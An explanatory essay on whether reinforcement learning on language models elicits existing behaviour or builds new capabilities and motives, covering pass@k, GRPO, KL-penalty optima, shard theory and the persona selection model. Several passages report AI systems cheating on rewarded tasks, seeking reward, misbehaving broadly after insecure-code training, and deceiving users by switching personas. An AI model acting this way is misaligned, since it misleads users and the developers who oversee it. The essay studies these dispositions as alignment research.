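# Does reinforcement learning on language models draw out existing behaviour or build new computation?

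## What would count as eliciting a behaviour, and what as building one?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network, which uses by far the most data. At each point in an enormous body of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights (its stored numbers) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The result is a base model. All later training is called post-training, and a growing part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score determines which of them become more likely.

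Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally, while others think it builds procedures, and perhaps goals, that the base model lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) brought this dispute to prominence by comparing trained models with their base models when both get many attempts at each problem.

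### From text prediction to reinforcement

Predicting text well requires many skills. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it, a network needs some method for multiplying. Likewise, a network predicts a novel better if it tracks what each character wants. After pretraining, a base model therefore has many skills and can portray many characters, but it doesn't reliably use these abilities on request. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

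Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model such a habit. Developers collect questions with written-out answers and train the model to assign those answers a higher probability. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes a version for reasoning models in which each example contains a question, a rationale and a final answer, and the model learns to reproduce the rationale and answer. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully selected set of text.

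Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, uses questions and an automatic check, such as comparison with a known result or a set of unit tests, instead of written-out answers. In each round, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model samples several candidate solutions, or rollouts, to a question. The check gives each correct solution a score of 1 and the rest 0. An update to the weights then makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and the next round starts with the slightly changed model.

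The source of the training text matters for the dispute. In SFT, the text comes from outside the model, so it can contain things the model would never have written. In RLVR, the model writes every text that earns a reward, which is why some suspect that RLVR can only make existing behaviours more likely.

Developers usually apply these methods in sequence. The *Olmo 3* models (2025), which are openly documented, go through pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer documents, SFT, preference tuning (which uses pairs of better and worse answers) and then reinforcement learning. A separate run applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. A before-and-after comparison therefore often starts from a model that has already imitated many worked answers, and what is new relative to that model may differ from what is new relative to the base model.

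### "It could already do that" needs a budget

Reinforcement learning elicits a behaviour when it increases the likelihood of a behaviour that the starting model already produces within a stated sampling budget. It builds one when it produces a procedure or disposition that the starting model did not show within that budget. Whether a behaviour counts as elicited or built therefore depends on the starting model, the task and the budget, and people tend to leave out the budget.

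The claim that a model "could already do" something is empty unless it specifies how likely the model was to do it. The network's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability. A base model "can" write any proof that fits in its output, but only in the sense that a random typist can.

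The remedy is to ask how often the model succeeds. Let s be the probability that one sampled answer passes the check. The chance of at least one success in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is one in a thousand, that chance is 6% with 64 samples, 64% with 1,024 and 98% with 4,096, for the same model and question. Even 1,024 failures in a row don't show that s is zero, because at the usual 95% level they are compatible with any s up to about 0.3%. Researchers therefore speak of effective support, the set of outputs that a model produces often enough to appear in a feasible number of samples.

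The budget should also specify how long a response can be. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty reinforcement-trained models with the models they started from, all of which write out long reasoning before they answer. Yang picked problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The starting models scored 44% on these problems under that limit, but 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68%. On these problems, the gain that looked like new ability under the short limit came mostly from finishing within it.

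Yang credits reinforcement learning with new knowledge only where the starting model finishes all eight of its attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100. Yang allows for this by subtracting the reverse cases, where the trained model fails eight times and the starting model does not. Still, what counts as new depends a good deal on the choice of eight attempts.

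### Pass@k

The standard measure for such comparisons is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Its usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, with no training in between. On one example problem, a single sample had a 0.5% chance of being correct, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 samples.

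To estimate pass@k one could draw k answers and see whether any is right, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. Suppose a model gives 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three answers and 56 of them contain no correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

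The estimator assumes that samples are independent and, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes, that n is reasonably large relative to k. The estimate also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100.

At large k, a model can also succeed by lucky guessing, as Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths*. A program that guessed at random among 1,000 possible answers would have a pass@1,024 of 64%. Qu's remedy is to read a random sample of the successes and check that the reasoning is sound. Averages can also hide changes in which problems a model solves, since a trained model may solve some new problems but fail as many that it used to solve. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the starting and trained models on each question and count preservation (both succeed), expansion (only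 the trained model does) and shrinkage (only the starting model does).

### A test for creation

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (May 2026) object to the assumption that SFT elicits behaviour because it imitates, while reinforcement learning creates behaviour because it explores. SFT on answers from a stronger source can add behaviour that the model would not have produced alone. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from a reference model's, may only make existing answers more common.

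They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets. Training that shifts probability within this set is capability elicitation, and training that changes the set is capability creation, or construction. The test is to draw many more samples from the starting model and look for the behaviour that training made common. If it turns up, the gain was elicitation, however much the benchmark score rose.

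Li and Liu expect four kinds of case. Some behaviours are common in the starting model, and training makes them more consistent. Others are rare enough to be missing from a single attempt but present in a larger batch. A third kind lies behind what they call barriers, because it requires a series of individually unlikely steps, as in long work with tools. They argue that training can reach these behaviours only if it preserves partial progress, through search, rewards for intermediate steps, or feedback from an environment. The fourth kind is so far outside the model's support that there is nothing to reward, so it requires new information.

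The line between tail and barrier seems less clear than the scheme suggests. If a problem takes ten steps and a model has a one-in-five chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in ten million attempts. That is a barrier for a university group but perhaps a tail for someone with enough computers. Li and Liu concede that there is no unique way to estimate accessible support. They also argue from the form of the training objective and report no experiments. Only experiments can show whether a model that improves on easy problems can then, without any added search, solve harder ones that its starting version never solved.

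An alternative is to measure information instead of samples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a model can fail before training whether a capability is latent or absent. The difference should appear in how much information the model has to absorb before it succeeds. Their measure sums the model's loss on each training label just before it learns from that label, then subtracts the loss the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples. The result, in bits, is the predictive structure that has passed from the data into the weights. This avoids having to choose a k. But the measure is defined for labelled examples, so it does not carry over directly to RLVR, which supplies scores instead of labels.

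### Outputs, computations and dispositions

Sampling tests look at outputs. Even if a model could produce an output before reinforcement learning, the computation inside the network that now produces it may be new. The model may also have a new disposition, meaning a standing tendency across many outputs, such as a goal or a readiness to cheat.

A claim that reinforcement learning added "nothing new" needs to specify a level of description, such as the final answer or the written steps that lead to it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) pretrained a network from scratch on an artificial language of letter strings, so everything the network had seen was known. One rule lets it replace "ae" with "c", another lets it replace "bc" with "a", and pretraining showed it only steps that applied a single rule. By those rules "bae" becomes "bc",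 and "bc" becomes "a". Reinforcement learning rewarded only a well-formed answer with the right final letter, yet during that training the network began to use compressed steps such as "bae" straight to "a". The final answer is an old output reached by a new written step, which only combines two old skills. The study examined only what the network wrote, so the pretrained network may already have worked out both replacements internally before writing the first.

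Qu trained small models on two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the string left by one place, and adding three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 52817 into 28175 and then into 58175. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. By the definition above, a model that later solves such problems has constructed a new solution, though from primitives (the individual skills used as steps) that it already had.

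Even that zero depended on which problems Qu tested. One of the three models, Gemma-3-1B, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on the mixed problems from zero to 48%, while the other two models stayed at zero.

Dispositions are harder to measure, because goals cannot be counted the way correct answers can. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which training on nearly identical outputs produces different dispositions. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for go on to misbehave broadly, but not if the prompts in the same training data explicitly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Testing whether the base model could already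 write insecure code would not detect the difference in dispositions.

### Predicting motives from pretraining text

For alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values their developers intend, dispositions matter most. A base model can write a villain's lines, so in one sense the villain is already within its support, but training may change whether the model acts that way by default. If post-training mostly selects among characters learned in pretraining, as in the persona selection model, the pretraining text is a good guide to a trained model's motives. If rewards instead create new motives, as one would expect from shard theory, a developer who knew that text thoroughly could still be surprised. The less a model learns during reinforcement, the more completely Marks and colleagues expect its persona to account for its behaviour.

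*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that pretraining text shapes a model's later behaviour. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI, then had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. A difference remained after the models received identical post-training and a prompt asking for a helpful and harmless assistant, with misaligned choices at 34% without the added text and 9% with it.

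That post-training consisted of SFT and preference tuning, with no RLVR, so the experiment could not test whether the gap Tice and colleagues found would survive a long run of rewards on the model's own answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that further fine-tuning and reinforcement can erode values a model acquired late, and proposes putting them into pretraining in the hope that they last longer.

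## What do shard theory and the persona selection model say reinforcement does?

Whether rewards can erode values that a model learned in pretraining depends on what a reward does to the network, and shard theory and the persona selection model differ on this. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory in 2022, mainly with people and reinforcement-trained agents in mind. It traces an agent's values to the behaviour that earned rewards. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is about AI assistants built on language models, and it traces an assistant's motives to the pretraining text instead.

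### Values as a record of past rewards

In shard theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that is active in some situations. Pope and Turner call each such influence a shard. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the person's brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so they come more readily in similar situations.

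LawrenceC's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), a critical summary, illustrates the theory with a baby drinking juice. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever led the baby to drink. From then on, seeing juice activates a "juice shard" that pushes the baby towards drinking. The shard does nothing in a room without juice. The theory also predicts that most shards attach to things in the agent's world model, its internal picture of how the world works, so the baby comes to want juice rather than the taste of sugar or the reward itself.

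Shards can work against each other. A concern for health may steer someone away from a sweet shop, so the desire for sweets isn't activated or rewarded there and slowly loses influence. Two agents with the same reward function can also end up with different values if their experiences come in a different order, because each tends to repeat and strengthen what it happened to try early on.

LawrenceC sympathises with these ideas but finds them imprecise. Nobody has a precise definition of a shard, or a procedure for finding one inside a network. One can also divide almost any agent's behaviour into fragments, even if the agent maximises a single quantity, so finding fragments is little evidence for shard theory. The more distinctive claim is that the fragments have different goals, and LawrenceC says this doesn't match his experience of his own motives.

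### Turner's case against reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a well-trained agent will not necessarily want reward, even though textbooks commonly define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. He thinks training will not usually produce a "reward optimizer", by which he means an agent that reliably prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward.

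Suppose you eat pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it: that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, that you should lift the slice to your mouth. Because none of these thoughts is about reward, you become more inclined to seek out friends and pizza, but not reward itself.

Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's computations for recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, its decisions still come from computations about trash, so it has no reason to press the button. It even has a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would lead it to put away less trash.

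One objection is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness and did not produce creatures that maximise it. He adds that if an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for pursuing the goal, or red objects, as for pursuing reward. LawrenceC thinks the objection gets stronger as training becomes more varied, because fewer things will then go along with reward in every task. Turner similarly grants that an agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets might have its thoughts about reward strengthened by both tasks, and its thoughts about mazes by only one. Language models are trained on many kinds of task, so this concern applies more to them than to a trash robot.

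Another objection relies on theorems showing that some algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but these theorems assume that the agent explores very thoroughly. Turner points out that an algorithm with this guarantee could send you across the world to take cocaine, and that no sensible agent explores like that. A comment on LawrenceC's essay describes a game-playing system that could earn an enormous reward from a glitch by making 300 exact moves. Training won't teach the system those moves if it never happens to make them.

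Turner has since narrowed the argument. In the original essay, he described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he noted that this is not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. An update changes whatever weights would make the rewarded action more likely, including some that had little to do with producing it. If a model reaches an answer by algebra while another part of the network makes the same answer more likely by guesswork, the update can strengthen both. In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that RLVR normally uses.

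### A theory for learners that start with little

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a research programme that relates the rewards a reinforcement-learning agent receives to the values it learns. The Alignment Forum's entry on *shard theory* also defines it in terms of the values these agents learn. For people, the theory assumes that the cortex starts with random connections and that the brain learns to predict its inputs and learns from rewards.

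Pope qualified the assumption about random connections in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. He said that genes shape the initial wiring and supply some reflexes, but that the wiring carries little information about behaviour. Roughly, rewards from simple built-in circuits teach a baby to want things such as juice. Its knowledge of the world, including what juice is, comes from prediction, which goes on alongside the rewards throughout life.

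A language model doesn't fit this division of labour. Predicting and acting are separate for a baby, so it can learn to predict what its mother will do without acting like her. A base model writes what it predicts a person would write, so pretraining gives it ways of acting as well as knowledge before reinforcement learning starts. Turner wrote in 2022 that putting a pretrained language model into a reinforcement-learning setup changes the computations that training starts from, in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

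Turner later explained what he had missed. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal. He argued that an agent has no concept of reward at that stage, so its rewards strengthen other things, and by the time it learns the concept it already has other goals. This may well be right for children and for a robot that learns from scratch. But language models are already "literate", as Turner put it, when reinforcement begins. They have learned the concept of reward from text, along with the stereotype of the clever AI that seeks it.

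If a model already does some reasoning about how to get a high reward, rewards can strengthen that reasoning too. The 2022 essay described this as the most direct route to a reward optimizer, in which an agent already makes some decisions for the sake of reward and training then generalises the habit. Pretraining makes it much easier for this process to start. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a reward optimizer, which he distinguishes from a model that only exploits flaws in how a task was specified.

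Pope had already described a motive that doesn't depend on past rewards. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. After an injection that mimicked severe salt deprivation, the same rats went straight to the sprayer for more. Pope's explanation is that genes connect a lack of salt to whatever the rat has learned to associate with salt, so something the rat has always disliked can become a goal.

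He compared this to statistical conditioning, which restricts a probability distribution to the cases that meet some condition. In his view, ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to sampling from an agent's possible behaviours, restricted to those that earn a high reward. When the agent is a pretrained language model, this view is close to the strictest form of the persona selection model.

### Post-training as evidence about a character

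Marks and colleagues claim that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their view, users mostly interact with this character, so one should predict what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

They describe the refinement as an update of probabilities. After pretraining, the model in effect holds many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example, consisting of a prompt x and a response y, is evidence about which hypothesis is right. In symbols:

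P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being sincere and 10% to it being sarcastic. Training then rewards a response that a sarcastic character is ten times as likely as a sincere one to give. This raises the probability of a sarcastic Assistant to about 53%. The training can affect conversations on other subjects because a sarcastic character is usually sarcastic about more than one subject.

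Six responses like this one would raise a character with a prior probability of one in a million to about even odds, if each counts as independent evidence. So even if post-training only selects among existing characters, it may select one that a developer would never have seen in thousands of samples from the base model. But under the formula, a character with zero prior probability can't gain any.

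The persona selection model allows post-training to teach new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows the syntax Claude uses to call Anthropic's tools, so Claude has to learn it later. Marks and colleagues describe this as the network learning that the Assistant knows this syntax. They don't claim that the Assistant is the same in every context, or that its character explains everything an AI system does.

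How much the character explains depends partly on whether post-training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, such as writing good code. Marks and colleagues call this premise "post-training as elicitation" and say that how far it holds is very poorly understood. In support, they cite a 2025 study in which Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. They also cite evidence against it from a study by Donoway and colleagues, in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

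On a stricter view, fine-tuning is roughly the same as conditioning, so the trained model remains a pure predictor of text with a revised estimate of who is writing. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong, and one of their experiments is evidence against it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which task to give it, a simple probability problem for heads or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, while across many versions of the test its base model was usually close to even. The user reports the coin flip, so a pure predictor should not favour the outcome that the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the model's other writing, or that the network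 itself may have acquired preferences.

### Why reuse a character?

Marks and colleagues also argue that reusing a character is the simplest way to fit the training data. The network can already portray agents with all sorts of goals, and post-training targets behaviour that a knowledgeable and helpful person could plausibly show in conversation. Adapting an existing character requires less change than building a separate goal-directed system, and neural networks are probably biased towards such reuse. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

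The argument is strongest for chat. It is less clear what kind of character would work alone for days on a code repository and a test suite. Marks and colleagues accept that the bias towards characters might fade if developers trained models on tasks such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from random starting weights.

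A model that only portrays familiar characters could still acquire a new disposition in how it chooses among them. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole deceives its users. Sampling the base model would produce both characters but would not reveal the rule for switching between them.

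Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation premise to weaken as developers scale up post-training, and they are unsure whether the tendency to reuse characters will weaken with it. They saw no sign that their model had become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. By contrast, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is already an incomplete account of how AI systems behave.

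A commenter on the persona selection essay had a different complaint, that most of its evidence would have seemed to fit whichever way the experiments came out. If training on insecure code had not made models misbehave broadly, for example, one could have said that most people who write such code are just careless. The reply was that the size of the malicious minority doesn't matter, since the prediction is only that malice becomes more common than before training. The formula above supports this, because a character's probability rises according to how much better it predicts the response than the others do. But deciding which character predicts a response best takes judgement, so the commenter seems right to value predictions made in advance over explanations of known results.

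### What each account predicts

Under both theories, whether we should expect reinforcement learning to elicit something or construct it depends on whether that thing is a skill or a motive.

| If reinforcement learning... | Shard theory suggests | The persona selection model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| mostly makes existing behaviour more likely | tendencies from pretraining, with rewards deciding which grow strong and in which situations | a character that the base model could already portray |
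| builds new skills | skills tied to the situations in which they earned rewards | much the same character, with more skills |
| builds new motives | motives that reflect the history of rewards, whether or not any character had them | behaviour that the Assistant's character does not explain |

Most experiments on this question measure skills, usually in mathematics or programming. A clear demonstration that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems would therefore not refute the persona selection model.

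*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives a more direct test. If post-training selects and refines an existing character, the base model should already contain all of that character's ingredients, and researchers should be able to learn a good deal about the trained model by questioning the base model.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for some of these ingredients inside Olmo 3. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and pushing the activity along it strengthens the trait. The researchers extracted these vectors from early versions of the base model and found that they still steered the model after SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. They conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. The result shows that post-training kept the directions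 formed in pretraining, but a search for old directions can't show whether the model also acquired new motives. It is therefore better evidence for the first row of the table than against the third.

Another commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues expected heavy reinforcement to distort the Assistant gradually, without a separate agent ever forming behind it. The result might descend from a character in the pretraining text but resemble none of the characters there, much as a bat's wing is descended from a leg. The pretraining text would then be little help in predicting what the model does, even if the process could be called selection followed by refinement.

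### Does elicitation refute shard theory?

Shard theory ought to predict that reinforcement learning on language models draws out existing behaviour. Shard theorists hold that rewards build values, but the theory says this happens by strengthening what an agent already does. The juice shard, for example, begins with a baby that happened to drink some juice. Turner adds that a network updates more easily along lines it already has. Someone who runs away from wolves, and is then frightened by a bear, can readily learn to run away from large furry animals in general. If a network can already portray a patient tutor or a cheat, those portrayals are obvious candidates for rewards to strengthen.

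If reinforcement draws out existing behaviour, that does undermine shard theory's account of where values come from. According to LawrenceC, shard theory is narrower than its rivals partly because it claims that values must come from past reinforcement. In a language model, the tendencies would instead come from predicting text, and reinforcement would determine how strong they become and when they are active. A defender could reply that pretraining shapes a network in much the same way, and Turner says that a similar lesson applies to loss signals, the measures of error that pretraining reduces. But then the claim is only that values come from some kind of training, which Marks and colleagues would also accept.

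Evidence that reinforcement builds new computation wouldn't refute shard theory either. Turner describes reward as creating new lines of thought as well as strengthening old ones, such as the thought that one shouldn't buy pizza when nearly full. Because shard theory fits both outcomes, neither gives it much support. It would count more against the theory if a model's motives didn't depend on where it had earned its rewards. Suppose developers rewarded a model for cheating on hard programming tasks and for honesty everywhere else. Shard theory predicts that the model would cheat mainly on those tasks, so it would be difficult for the theory to explain a model that became equally dishonest in every setting.

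The persona selection model predicts that training a model on one behaviour will also change other behaviours that fit the same character. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States has 38 states. A question about states has nothing in common with a question about birds except that the same sort of author might answer both. Turner's point about existing abstractions can also account for this if the network already has one for "nineteenth-century author", but the persona selection model explains it more naturally.

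*RL creates split personas*, a 2026 essay, combines shard theory with the persona selection model. Suppose a training environment rewards cheating. Each update makes the model somewhat more inclined to cheat, both in general and in similar situations specifically. Rewards from other environments cancel much of the general effect but leave part of the specific one. The model ends up portraying whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in each context. If this is right, further training in good character may never make a model reliable while developers also train it in environments that reward misbehaviour. The essay describes this idea as likely but far from proven, and contains no new experiments.

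A shard theorist could accept nearly all of this and call the context-bound persona a shard. The remaining dispute would be whether such a context activates a whole character, with its own beliefs and other traits, or only a habit of cheating. Researchers could test this by rewarding a model for one kind of cheating in one kind of task, then checking whether traits they never rewarded also change in that task and nowhere else.

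## How can reinforcement change a model when it only scores the model's own samples?

In RLVR, a short calculation determines how a reward changes a network's weights, and the reward enters it only as a number attached to an answer the model has already written. This calculation supports the claim that RLVR can only make existing behaviours more likely, but much more strongly for a single update than for a long run of them.

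### One update

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods often train a second network, a critic, to estimate how well the model should do on a question. GRPO instead compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and the checker passes two of them. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

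A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

The two correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58. The training program then computes

g = (1/G) Σ A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x)

and moves the weights a small distance in the direction g. Here x is the question, G is the number of answers (eight), y_i is the i-th answer and A_i is its advantage. θ stands for the network's weights, and π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that a network with those weights gives to that answer. The symbol ∇_θ, the gradient, gives the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly increases whatever follows it. The update therefore pushes the log-probability of each correct answer up and that of each wrong answer down.

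An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct answer, and discourages the correct steps in an answer that goes wrong only in the last line.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong scores the whole update simplifies to

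g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where k is the number of correct answers, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. The update moves the weights towards what the correct answers have in common and away from what the wrong ones have in common. Its size depends on σ, the standard deviation, which is largest when half the answers are correct.

This procedure raises the average score because of a result called the policy gradient. For one question, the expected reward J is the sum over all possible answers of π_θ(y | x) r(x, y). The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

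∇_θ J = E[ r(x, y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where E is the average over answers sampled from the model itself. Anyone who can sample answers and score them can therefore estimate which change to the weights would raise the expected reward. They don't need a worked solution or any knowledge of how the checker works. The network never receives the score as an input, either. The score only scales the update, which is close to what Turner meant by calling reward a "cognition-updater".

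Subtracting the group average makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the training objective, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes. In large groups, a question with a 1% success rate gets about five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. The version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds a KL penalty and a clipping rule. The clipping rule limits how much a large change in an answer's probability, based on one batch, can improve the objective.

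### When every answer fails

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and so is g. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, this is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time, 66% for one it solves 5% of the time, and 92% for one it solves 1% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

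A KL penalty still acts on a silent group, but it only pulls the model back towards the reference model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from a GRPO run on 30 prompts but did learn from a run on 1,000. The suggested explanation is that the model soon gave uniform answers to most of the 30 prompts, sometimes all unsafe, and those prompts then stopped contributing to learning. This remains a guess because the researchers did not report how many groups were silent.

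A rare success has a large effect. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer in an evenly split group. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total in both groups. A question's difficulty changes how often it yields a group with both correct and incorrect answers, but not the total squared advantage of such a group.

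### The optimum under a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the reference model π_ref is usually the model that the run started from, and training tries to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the probabilities could take any values, the best possible model would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

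where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

This optimum only reweights the answers the reference model can already give, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the probability of each correct answer grows by the same factor relative to that of any wrong answer. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, the ratio is still nine to one at the optimum.

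The reweighting can still be drastic. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and it multiplies the odds of success:

| Starting success rate | Groups of eight with at least one success | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the optimum of the objective, and the middle column shows how often training would get any information about how to reach it. For the one-in-a-million problem, it would take about 125,000 groups, on average, to produce one success. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum becomes the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which is the view of reinforcement as conditioning that Pope proposed.

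### The Invisible Leash

Wu and colleagues generalize these observations in a theorem that RLVR will never find a correct answer outside the base model's support, the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. The model can't sample such an answer, so it never earns a reward for it, and no update can raise its probability.

The argument assumes that some answers have a probability of exactly zero, that each update uses only samples from the current model, and that training can't change the probability of an answer that hasn't been sampled. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the first two conditions rarely hold in practice, since a softmax gives every answer some probability. One of their corollaries, that the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's with unlimited samples, is also trivial if the base model gives every answer some probability, because it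 would then solve every problem that has an answer.

A second theorem therefore covers answers whose probability is tiny but above zero, for example below one in 10,000. It sets an upper limit on such an answer's probability after the next update. The limit depends mainly on δ, the KL divergence between the current model and the base model, and is at least √(2δ) whenever √(2δ) is below one. Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 0.37, at which point the limit is 0.86 or higher. So once a model has learned anything substantial, the theorem allows a formerly negligible answer to become the usual one, which makes it a much weaker restriction than the name "leash" suggests.

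The original paper also claimed that RLVR always makes the model's answers less varied. A revised version gives a counterexample in which a model's answers become more varied when reweighting raises its accuracy from 10% to 50%. The revision also proves that ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model at large k, as some experiments have found, the loss must come from differences between real training and ideal reweighting.

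### What the base model has to cover

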